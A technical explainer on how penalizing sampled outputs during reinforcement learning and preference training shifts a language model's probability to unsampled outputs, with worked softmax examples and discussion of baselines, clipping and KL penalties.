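# How penalizing sampled outputs shifts a language model's probability to outputs that were never sampled

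## How training on samples changes a model's output probabilities

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities add up to one. After the model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually refine it by collecting outputs, having people or programs judge them, and adjusting the model to make good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely. Because the total stays at one, any probability that training takes away from one output must go to others. Some of the outputs that gain probability may never have appeared during training, so nobody has judged them.

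Training steps that lower an output's probability are common. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds them in reinforcement learning, preference optimization and machine unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge or text from an already trained model.

### From logits to probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. For a token $v$ with logit $z_v$, the probability is

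$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Probability after the "Sydney" logit falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Canberra | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The most likely token, "Sydney", is wrong. The last column gives the probabilities after lowering only its logit. The logits of "Canberra", the right answer, and "Melbourne", another wrong one, have not changed, but both probabilities have grown by the same factor, about 1.73, because the sum in the denominator has shrunk. Real training rarely changes only one logit. An update changes the network's weights, which affect all the logits, so the result also depends on how the other logits change.

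A model writes a response one token at a time, sampling a token, appending it to the text, and computing new probabilities for the next position. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore mostly work with log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied. The word "output" can mean a complete response or, in the analysis of a single generation step, one token.

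### Rewards, baselines and advantages

In reinforcement learning, the training program gives the model a prompt and samples a response, drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. A grader then assigns the response a number, called the reward. For mathematics, the grader can be a program that checks the final answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. For open-ended tasks, the grader is often a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgments.

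A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, typically an estimate of the model's average reward on that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of a response if its advantage is positive, meaning it did better than usual, and lowers that probability if the advantage is negative.

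The oldest rule of this kind is REINFORCE, which goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In modern notation, the change in the model's weights $\theta$ after one sampled response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $b$ the baseline and $\alpha$ a small positive step size. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of weight change that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights in this direction, and a negative advantage moves them in the opposite direction, which is called a negative update. The formula contains only the sampled output $y$. A negative update lowers the probability of $y$, but the formula does not determine which other outputs should receive that probability.

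Because probabilities sum to one, the gradient factor averages to zero over the model's own outputs. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and serves only to reduce noise. But the baseline also determines the sign of each sample's update. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, a wrong answer produces no update without a baseline, but a negative update with a baseline of 0.5. The two schemes agree when averaged over infinitely many samples, but they can differ in a real run, which has only a handful of samples per prompt.

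Methods built on this rule are called policy gradient methods, and *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes them as the most common reinforcement learning algorithms in the later training of language models. One of them, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses an additional network to compute its baseline and also limits the size of each change. To do this, it compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under the version that generated it. Once a penalized token's probability has fallen by more than a set fraction, that token stops contributing to updates until the program draws new samples.

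Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the additional network. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and compares them with one another. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and std the standard deviation of its rewards. Take eight answers to a mathematics problem, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are right, the single wrong answer has −2.65 and the right ones only +0.38. Whichever kind is rarer in the group gets the stronger push per answer. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no signal, a limitation that *A Brief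 Overview* (2026) points out.

In GRPO, all tokens of a response share its advantage. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without its stabilizing terms, GRPO pushes up the log-probability of every token in a correct response and pushes down that of every token in an incorrect one. The downward push also applies to the sound steps of a solution that went wrong only at the end. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) reviews GRPO and PPO as the most popular methods for language models.

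### Learning from preference pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a simpler route that needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from a dataset in which every entry holds a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. It also uses a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Let $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for the distance that training has moved the log-probability of a response $y$ from its starting point. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

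$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how much influence the reference model has. The loss falls when the preferred response's probability rises relative to that of the rejected one.

A training step on this loss combines an upward push on the probability of the preferred response with an equally weighted downward push on that of the rejected one. The weight starts at $\beta/2$, approaches zero as the model shifts toward the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and grows if the model shifts the other way. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the model degenerate, so even the original method needed some control over the strength of the penalty.

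The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −10, and training moves the preferred one to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The gap has grown from 0 to 8, as intended, but the preferred response is now about one-seventh as likely as it was. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. The probability that both responses lost must have gone to responses outside the pair.

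### On-policy data, off-policy data and the KL penalty

Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the current model has just sampled, and off-policy when the outputs come from an older version of the model or another source. REINFORCE and GRPO are designed to be on-policy, but in practice they become slightly off-policy because developers often take several training steps on one batch of samples before drawing the next.

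DPO is off-policy by default, and its training data can be far from what the model would write. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Training on such pairs may penalize text that the model being trained would hardly ever have written. On-policy penalties tend to fall on outputs with substantial probability, because those are the outputs that sampling usually produces. How probable the penalized output was affects where the removed probability goes. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) attributes a failure of long off-policy DPO runs to a "squeezing effect", in which most of the removed probability moves to the most likely other output.

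Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the current model, of the logarithm of the current probability divided by the reference probability. For identical models it is zero. Between the last two columns of the table above, with the earlier probabilities as the reference, it is about 0.12. Training then maximizes

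$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

that is, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto a few answers with high reward.

This objective has an exact solution, in which each output's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model. In the example, a reward of −1 for "Sydney", 0 for the other two cities and a $\beta$ of 1 give exactly the probabilities in the last column of the table. Training that reached the optimum under a KL penalty would divide the removed probability among equally rewarded outputs in proportion to their original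 probabilities.

Actual training is not guaranteed to reach that result, because it takes a limited number of steps, it uses only sampled outputs, and the network cannot adjust each probability separately. The penalty may also be weak or missing. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient to 0.04, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many later projects that train models to reason have switched it off.

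### What "never sampled" means

Softmax gives every output a probability greater than zero because exponentials are always positive. The model could therefore have produced even the outputs that a training run never sampled.

A training run samples only a small fraction of the possible outputs. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each, or about nine million responses per pass. Zhu and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems with eight responses each, or 60,000 per pass. By comparison, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different responses of only ten tokens.

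Most outputs that are never sampled are gibberish, but more probable ones can be missed too, especially when training uses few samples per question. An output with a probability of 1 percent has a 53 percent chance of being absent from 64 samples and a 92 percent chance of being absent from eight. That output would appear about ten thousand times if a million users sent the same prompt.

A training update can change the probability of outputs that were never sampled. Suppose that training penalizes "Sydney", and "Melbourne", which has never been sampled during the run, becomes more likely. This may be only because probabilities must sum to one, so the probability taken from "Sydney" had to go to other outputs. The update may also have changed features inside the network that both names depend on, which can make "Melbourne" more or less likely. Or the rise may come later, if the model starts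 to produce "Melbourne" occasionally and a grader that checks only for "Sydney" rewards it. From then on, training raises its probability directly. These causes can act together, and a rise in "Melbourne" alone does not show which of them were responsible.

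## Why penalizing a sample is not the mirror image of rewarding one

A negative update is a positive update with its sign reversed, so a small penalty on an output undoes an equally small reward for the same output. On average, it does not even matter whether training works through rewards or through penalties, as long as it uses outputs that the model has just sampled. The proof takes two lines:

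$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] - b\cdot 0$$

The first line requires only that probabilities sum to one. The baseline $b$ therefore drops out of the second line. The baseline may depend on the prompt but, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, must not depend on the sampled output.

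Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, a right one with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.9. One training scheme gives the right output a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, while another only penalizes, giving the right output 0 and the wrong one −1. Under the first scheme, one sample in ten is right, and it raises the right output's logit relative to the wrong one's by 0.9 times the step size. Under the second, nine samples in ten are wrong, and each raises the right output's relative logit by 0.1 times the step size. The average increase per sample is 0.09 times the step size under both schemes.

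However, a batch of eight samples has a 43 percent chance of containing no right output, in which case the first trainer leaves the model unchanged. The second trainer updates the model after almost every batch. Each update also changes the model that produces the next samples.

### Low and high baselines in a finite run

In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues studied this feedback in bandit problems, where a program repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options, called arms, and receives a reward for each choice. Each arm corresponds to an output. A low baseline gives most samples a positive advantage, so whatever arm the program draws becomes more likely, and the program will probably draw it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline gives most samples a negative advantage, so the program moves away from what it has just tried,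 which they call non-committal behavior.

The first experiment has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starting probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 percent, respectively. Training uses the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that, in this setting, divides the update to a sampled arm's logit by that arm's probability.

Baselines do more than reduce the variance of updates (their random scatter around the average), which is how their benefit is usually explained. To isolate these other effects, Chung and colleagues computed the baseline with the lowest possible variance and compared two others, one higher by 0.5 and one lower by 0.5. These two have the same variance because variance is a quadratic function of the baseline. With the lower baseline, the fifteen runs quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the middle arm. With the higher one, all fifteen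 reached the best arm, though more slowly.

A simpler experiment has two arms with rewards of 1 and 0. A baseline of −1 turns these into advantages of 2 and 1, so drawing either arm raises its probability. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent settled on the worse arm, from the smallest step size to the largest. Chung and colleagues prove that with any negative baseline, there is a positive probability of drawing the worse arm forever. Each draw of that arm makes the other less likely, and the other arm's probability can shrink so fast that it is never drawn.

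Their main theorem shows that, in the three-armed problem, natural policy gradient with the lowest-variance baseline converges to a worse arm with positive probability, while another baseline, with higher variance, leads to the best arm with probability 1. The better baseline lies between the two highest rewards, for example at 0.85. Drawing the best arm then gives an advantage of +0.15 and makes that arm more likely. Drawing the middle arm gives −0.15 and drawing the worst gives −0.85. Either penalty also makes the best arm more likely, because the removed probability goes to the other two arms. The best arm can therefore gain probability before it is ever sampled. But a penalty on the middle arm also raises the worst arm's probability, by the same factor as the best arm's.

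These proofs depend on the natural gradient, whose steps are very large for unlikely arms. Chung and colleagues prove that with the ordinary gradient, which REINFORCE follows, the policy in the two-armed problem converges to the better arm in probability. In their experiments, however, runs with a negative baseline could stay near the worse arm for a long time. They also tried the natural gradient on a task with many steps, in which an agent crosses four rooms to reach goals worth 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The policy again committed earlier with lower baselines, and with the lowest it ended up reaching no goal. Agents trained with higher baselines earned more, but their policies had not fully converged by the end.

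*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the model's current average reward makes a good baseline. Lower variance cannot be the reason, because with natural policy gradient the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. Instead, the baseline slows how fast an output's probability approaches one when the model keeps sampling it. Without a baseline and with positive rewards, the output's logit grows in proportion to the number of draws, and the probability left for everything else shrinks exponentially, so the model may never sample anything else.

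When the baseline is the average reward, the updates to an output's logit shrink as its probability approaches 1, because the average reward is then nearly that output's reward and the advantage is close to zero. The logit then grows only like $\log t$, and the probability left for the other outputs shrinks no faster than $1/t$, which is just slow enough to guarantee that the model will eventually sample something else. Mei and colleagues prove that training then converges to the best output with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall in reward falls in proportion to $1/t$. But this can take a long time. In a simulation with 20 outputs and very noisy rewards, the model began with a probability of 88 percent on the second-best output and took about eight million steps to move away from it.

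GRPO's group average estimates this baseline. Subtracting it penalizes below-average samples even when every reward is positive, and these penalties help keep an output that was sampled early by chance from gaining most of the probability.

### What one sample reveals

A reward identifies an output to move toward, while a penalty only rules one out. Suppose only one of a thousand equally likely answers can be right. Approving an answer identifies the right one and provides about 10 bits of information. Rejecting an answer leaves 999 candidates and provides only about 0.0014 bits.

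The difference between rewarding and penalizing an output depends on its probability. If we treat the model's probabilities as beliefs about which answer is right, approving an answer with probability $p$ supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, and rejecting it supplies $-\log_2(1-p)$. The two are equal when $p$ is one half. Above that, rejection is more informative, so penalties are most informative about confident mistakes. In the example of the Australian capital, the model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.67, so rejecting it supplies 1.6 bits, whereas approving it would have supplied only 0.6.

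Even then, a rejection does not identify the right answer. With "Sydney" excluded, the model would choose "Canberra" 73 percent of the time and "Melbourne" 27 percent, the same ratio as before. The preference for "Canberra" comes entirely from earlier training. If the model had favored "Melbourne", the same penalty would have raised the probability of "Melbourne" more.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) describes the same contrast, in which a positive update reinforces one choice and implicitly suppresses all its alternatives. It also measures how samples with positive and negative advantages contribute to the total gradient. The two contributions were similar in size, at 122 and 92 percent of the total, but the negative one was closer in direction to the total, with an average angle of 28.0 degrees compared with 40.5 for the positive one. The paper concludes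 that correcting errors drives learning more than reinforcing known solutions does. The angles support a weaker conclusion, because they show which samples set the direction of the update, not how much each sample reveals about the right answer.

### A ceiling for rewards and no floor for penalties

A log-probability cannot rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. Rewarding or penalizing an output with probability $p$ changes its logit by an amount proportional to $1-p$. Rewards therefore make later updates smaller by moving $p$ toward one, while penalties move $p$ toward zero, where updates approach their maximum size.

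Even with only two outputs, penalizing one is not equivalent to rewarding the other, and repetition makes the difference very large. Suppose each output starts with a probability of one half, and each update changes the difference between their logits by $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the output being rewarded or penalized. A hundred rewards for the first output raise its probability to about 0.99. A hundred rewards for the second lower the first's probability to about 0.01, whereas a hundred penalties on the first lower it to about $10^{-43}$.

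In on-policy training, such a series is very unlikely because the model seldom samples an output that has become rare. An output with probability $p$ appears in a share $p$ of the samples, so the average push is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. In off-policy training, the trainer can repeatedly penalize a response from a fixed dataset, however unlikely the model has become to write it.

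In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show this effect in Llama 3 8B. They had the model write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school math problems, then trained it on this fixed set with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, without a baseline or a KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions no longer contained the phrase "The answer is", which the grader needed to find the result.

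To fix this, the researchers weight each penalty by the response's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, capped at 1. As the response becomes rarer, its penalty shrinks, much as it would in on-policy training. Rewards keep their full weight. With this change, training remained stable, and accuracy was substantially higher than when the researchers discarded all the wrong solutions.

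### Clipping in PPO and GRPO

GRPO shares PPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move, and this limit works differently for rewards and penalties. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. In the form given in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, a token with advantage $A$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

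The clip function replaces any value outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest limit. The cutoff for $\rho$ is therefore $1-\epsilon$ for penalized tokens and $1+\epsilon$ for rewarded ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that these cutoffs remove the incentive for further change but don't hold the ratio in place. Updates on other tokens can still move the probability past the limit.

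The limits scale with a token's starting probability, so their effect depends on where the token starts. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a rewarded token that starts at 0.01 stops contributing at 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system built on GRPO, identifies the tight limit on low-probability tokens as an obstacle to exploration and sets a higher upper limit. A penalized token that starts at 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before the lower limit takes effect, which frees 0.18 of probability for other tokens.

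Rewards and penalties also differ in how heavily they can weigh in an update. The gradient of $\rho A$ is proportional to $\rho$. The clip keeps this weight from exceeding $1+\epsilon$ for a rewarded token but sets no upper bound for a penalized one. If a penalized token has become ten times as likely since sampling, its penalty weighs ten times as much. In the setup that *DCPO* (2025) reports for DAPO, a separate rule caps the ratio at 10 for negative advantages.

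Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of clipping by training models on random rewards. The rewards were unrelated to the response and symmetric around zero, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes should cancel on average. The researchers tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell during training in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, so clipping alone had made them more deterministic.

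Language models usually have one dominant next token. Before training, the Qwen model that Park and colleagues examined gave its top token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions. When training penalizes the dominant token, unlikely tokens gain probability and can quickly pass the clip's upper limit, which then blocks further rewards for them. When training rewards the dominant token, unlikely tokens lose probability and fall below the clip's lower limit, which then blocks further penalties for them. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. In a model with freshly initialized weights, which has no dominant tokens, entropy stayed roughly constant.

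To compare the two limits, Park and colleagues made four copies of a model after a first update and varied only the clipping in the second, this time with real rewards. The lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005, and the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016. In longer runs on math problems, removing the upper limit raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts from 53.5 to 58.5 percent. Removing the lower limit instead reduced the share to 50.2 percent, but with three runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 4.7 points, this drop could be due to chance.

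### Exact gradients

If a trainer could average over all possible outputs instead of drawing samples, low and high baselines would have the same effect in on-policy training. Chung and colleagues plotted the path of the exact gradient in their three-armed problem, and it is the same for every baseline. The downward push on a penalized output would also fade as its probability $p$ approached 0, because the average push is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches either 0 or 1.

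The difference in information would disappear only if the rewards distinguished between all the outputs. A reward function that gives −1 to one bad output and 0 to everything else is equivalent to one that gives 0 to the bad output and 1 to everything else. Under either function, any model that never produces the bad output is optimal, and the exact gradient does not depend on whether a substitute is good or poor. Which substitute gains most depends on the model's existing probabilities, and the formula for a single training step gives the exact relationship.

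Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1. From the second step on, it can introduce a bias that remains even with exact averaging, because the bias comes from the objective rather than from noise.

Baseline invariance fails off-policy. If the samples come from a distribution $\mu$ that differs from the current model $\pi$, the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is no longer zero. It equals $-\nabla\,\text{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, the direction that brings the model closer to $\mu$. Subtracting a positive baseline therefore adds a push away from the data, and subtracting a negative one adds a pull toward them, as Le Roux and colleagues show. Averaging over more samples does not remove this term.

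Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed off-policy REINFORCE when every output has its own logit. If the baseline is below the average reward of the data, the trained model earns a higher average reward than the data and usually keeps probability on many outputs. Once the baseline reaches that average, the model generally ends up with all its probability on a single output, which may not be the best one. They confirmed this with exact updates in a bandit with 100 arms and an average reward of about 0.54. The model kept probability on many arms when the baseline was just below that average, but on only one when the baseline was at or above it.

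Chung and colleagues found the reverse effect on-policy, where a high baseline preserved variety. On-policy, a penalized output soon stops appearing, so it is no longer penalized. When the data come from a fixed source, the penalties continue and can eliminate one output after another.

Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, updating the model that generated the samples only every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the average reward of each group of eight responses, as in GRPO. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, with rewards of +1 and −1, made training more stable. They recommend giving somewhat more weight to successes than to failures when data are off-policy. Le Roux and colleagues, however, got their best accuracy when correct solutions carried only 10 to 20 percent of the total weight. The findings are compatible because Le Roux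 and colleagues' penalties fade as a response becomes rare, while those of Arnal and colleagues do not.

A KL penalty can also stop a penalized response's probability from falling without limit. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) analyzes updates that subtract $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ from the reward of each response $y$. As a penalized response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, this term raises its reward until the increase offsets the penalty. At the optimum, every response has the same adjusted reward. If the baseline is the group average, every advantage is then zero, regardless of where the samples came from, and the updates stop.

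Cao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of off-policy updates, only two methods keep the optimal model a stationary point of training. The first is this combination of a KL penalty with a suitable baseline. The second reweights each whole response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, which is impractical for long texts because the variance typically grows exponentially with length.

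## Where the removed probability goes in one training step

Where the probability goes depends on which logits the training step changes. If the step lowers only the penalized output's logit, the probabilities of all other outputs grow by the same factor. A step along the ordinary softmax gradient also raises the other logits, with the largest increases for the most likely outputs, so an unlikely output can lose probability without being penalized.

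Both results follow from a few lines of algebra on a single softmax over either the tokens at one position or, as an idealization, complete responses that each have their own logit. Below, $p_j$ is the probability of output $j$ before the step, $y$ is the penalized output, and $a$ is the step size times the size of the penalty.

### When only the penalized logit moves

Suppose a step lowers the logit of $y$ by $\delta$ and leaves all the others alone, as in the example of the Australian capital. In the denominator of the softmax, the term for $y$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-\delta}$ and the other terms stay the same. Every output $j$ other than $y$ then has the new probability

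$$p_j' = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_y\,(1 - e^{-\delta})}$$

The denominator does not depend on $j$, so all the other outputs grow by the same factor and keep their ratios to one another, which is called proportional redistribution. The factor increases with $\delta$ but never exceeds $1/(1-p_y)$, which it approaches as the probability of $y$ goes to zero. Penalizing an output with a probability of 0.6 therefore makes the others, including any bad ones, at most 2.5 times as likely, and penalizing one with a probability of 0.01 makes them at most about 1 percent more likely.

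Natural policy gradient, the variant of REINFORCE in the bandit experiments of Chung and colleagues, lowers the sampled output's logit by $a/p_y$ after a penalty. It may also shift all the logits by the same constant, which does not affect the probabilities. For small steps, every other log-probability rises by about $a$, whichever output was penalized. But the step is usually large when the output is rare. With $a = 0.1$ and $p_y = 0.001$, the logit falls by 100 and the output practically disappears, but the others gain only 0.1 percent because that was all the probability the output had.

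The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form. Let the current probabilities $p_j$ also be those of the reference model. The optimal probability $\pi_j$ is then proportional to $p_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}$. The reason is that at the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective, so $r_j - \beta\log(\pi_j/p_j)$ must have the same value for every output. If $y$ has a reward of $-c$ and everything else has a reward of 0, the result is

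$$\pi_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_y\,(1 - e^{-c/\beta})} \quad \text{for } j \neq y$$

This is the earlier formula with $\delta = c/\beta$. If a grader gives $-c$ to every output in a set, the same formula holds with the set's total probability in place of $p_y$.

### The ordinary softmax gradient

REINFORCE follows the gradient of the log-probability. Since $\log p_y$ equals $z_y$ minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, its derivative is $1 - p_y$ with respect to the logit of $y$ and $-p_j$ with respect to any other logit. A penalty reverses the signs:

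$$\Delta z_y = -a\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +a\,p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq y$$

All the other logits rise, but some of the other probabilities may not. To first order, an output's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change over all logits. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives this as a standard identity and notes that a group of outputs can therefore gain or lose probability even when none of their own logits change.

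The weighted average is

$$\sum_k p_k\,\Delta z_k = -a\,p_y(1-p_y) + a\sum_{k\neq y} p_k^2 = a\,(C - p_y), \qquad C = \sum_k p_k^2$$

The quantity $C$ is the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples coincide. As *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains, it measures concentration. It ranges from $1/n$ for $n$ equally likely outputs to 1 when a single output has all the probability. Subtracting the average from each logit's own change gives

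$$\Delta\log p_j \approx a\,(p_j + p_y - C) \quad \text{for } j \neq y$$

$$\Delta\log p_y \approx -a\,(1 - 2p_y + C)$$

An unpenalized output $j$ therefore gains probability only if its probability $p_j$ exceeds $C - p_y$. For a very rare output, $p_j$ is practically zero, so the output gains probability if the penalized output's probability $p_y$ was above $C$ and loses probability if $p_y$ was below $C$. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula with the same threshold.

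The most likely output always meets the condition. $C$ is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and a small penalty on the most likely output raises the probability of all the others. Other outputs can also meet the condition if the distribution is fairly flat. With two outputs at 0.30 and 0.28 and 42 more at 0.01 each, $C$ is about 0.17, so penalizing either of the top two makes the rare ones more likely. But when one output has at least half of the probability, no other output's probability can exceed $C$. Language models often give one token that much probability, and then only a penalty on that token makes very rare tokens more likely.

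A very rare output's log-probability can also fall further than it can rise. Because $C$ is at least $p_y^2$, it rises by at most $a(p_y - p_y^2)$, which is never more than $a/4$. It can fall by almost $a$ if the penalized output is rare and another output has almost all the probability.

### An example with five outputs

The table gives first-order changes at $a = 0.1$ for five outputs with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.049 and 0.001. Their collision probability is about 0.435. For comparison, the table also shows the changes under proportional redistribution, with the same amount removed from the penalized output.

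| Starting probability | First penalized, proportional | First penalized, ordinary gradient | Third penalized, proportional | Third penalized, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2.3% | −2.3% | +1.4% | +2.7% |
| 0.25 | +3.5% | +4.2% | +1.4% | −0.8% |
| 0.10 | +3.5% | +2.7% | −12.3% | −12.3% |
| 0.049 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +1.4% | −2.9% |
| 0.001 | +3.5% | +1.7% | +1.4% | −3.3% |

The first output is more likely than $C$, so penalizing it raises the probability of every other output. But the ordinary gradient gives the second output 74 percent of the removed probability, more than its proportional share of 63 percent, and gives the rarest output only about half of its proportional share.

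The third output has a probability of 0.10, well below $C$. Penalizing it raises only the first output's probability. That gain is 1.29 times the third output's loss, because the other three outputs also lose probability. Calculating the new probabilities exactly instead of to first order changes little. The rarest output then gains 1.6 percent in one case and loses 3.4 percent in the other.

With these numbers, the first training step can move an output's probability away from its value at the KL-regularized optimum. If the third output has a reward of $-\beta$ and the others have 0, the rarest output is about 7 percent more likely at the optimum than at the start. The KL penalty has no gradient at the start, because the model and its reference are identical. The first ordinary gradient step therefore depends only on the reward, and it makes the rarest output less likely. The penalty can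 correct this only in later steps.

### Averaging over the model's own samples

If every output has the same penalty, on-policy training should have no effect on average, because a constant reward only shifts the baseline. The threshold formula agrees. When $j$ itself is the sampled output, its log-probability changes by $a(2p_j - C - 1)$, which is the formula for the other outputs with an additional $-a$. The average over samples is therefore

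$$a\Big[\sum_y p_y\,(p_j + p_y - C) - p_j\Big] = a\,\big[p_j + C - C - p_j\big] = 0$$

In the example, a penalty on the first output raises the probability of the rarest output by 1.66 percent. Penalties on the second, third and fourth lower it by 1.84, 3.34 and 3.85 percent, and a penalty on the rarest output lowers it by 14.33 percent. The five changes average to zero when weighted by how often the model samples each output. The threshold $C$ is also the average probability of a sampled output, so a penalty raises the probability of very rare outputs when the sampled output is likelier than this average and lowers it when the sampled output is less likely.

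Suppose the rarest output is the only right answer and the grader penalizes the other four. The only change from the previous case is that the right answer is no longer penalized when it is sampled. Its average gain is 0.1 percent of 14.33 percent, or about 0.014 percent per sample. Individual samples move its probability up or down by a hundred times as much, so in a short run its probability depends mostly on which wrong answers the model samples.

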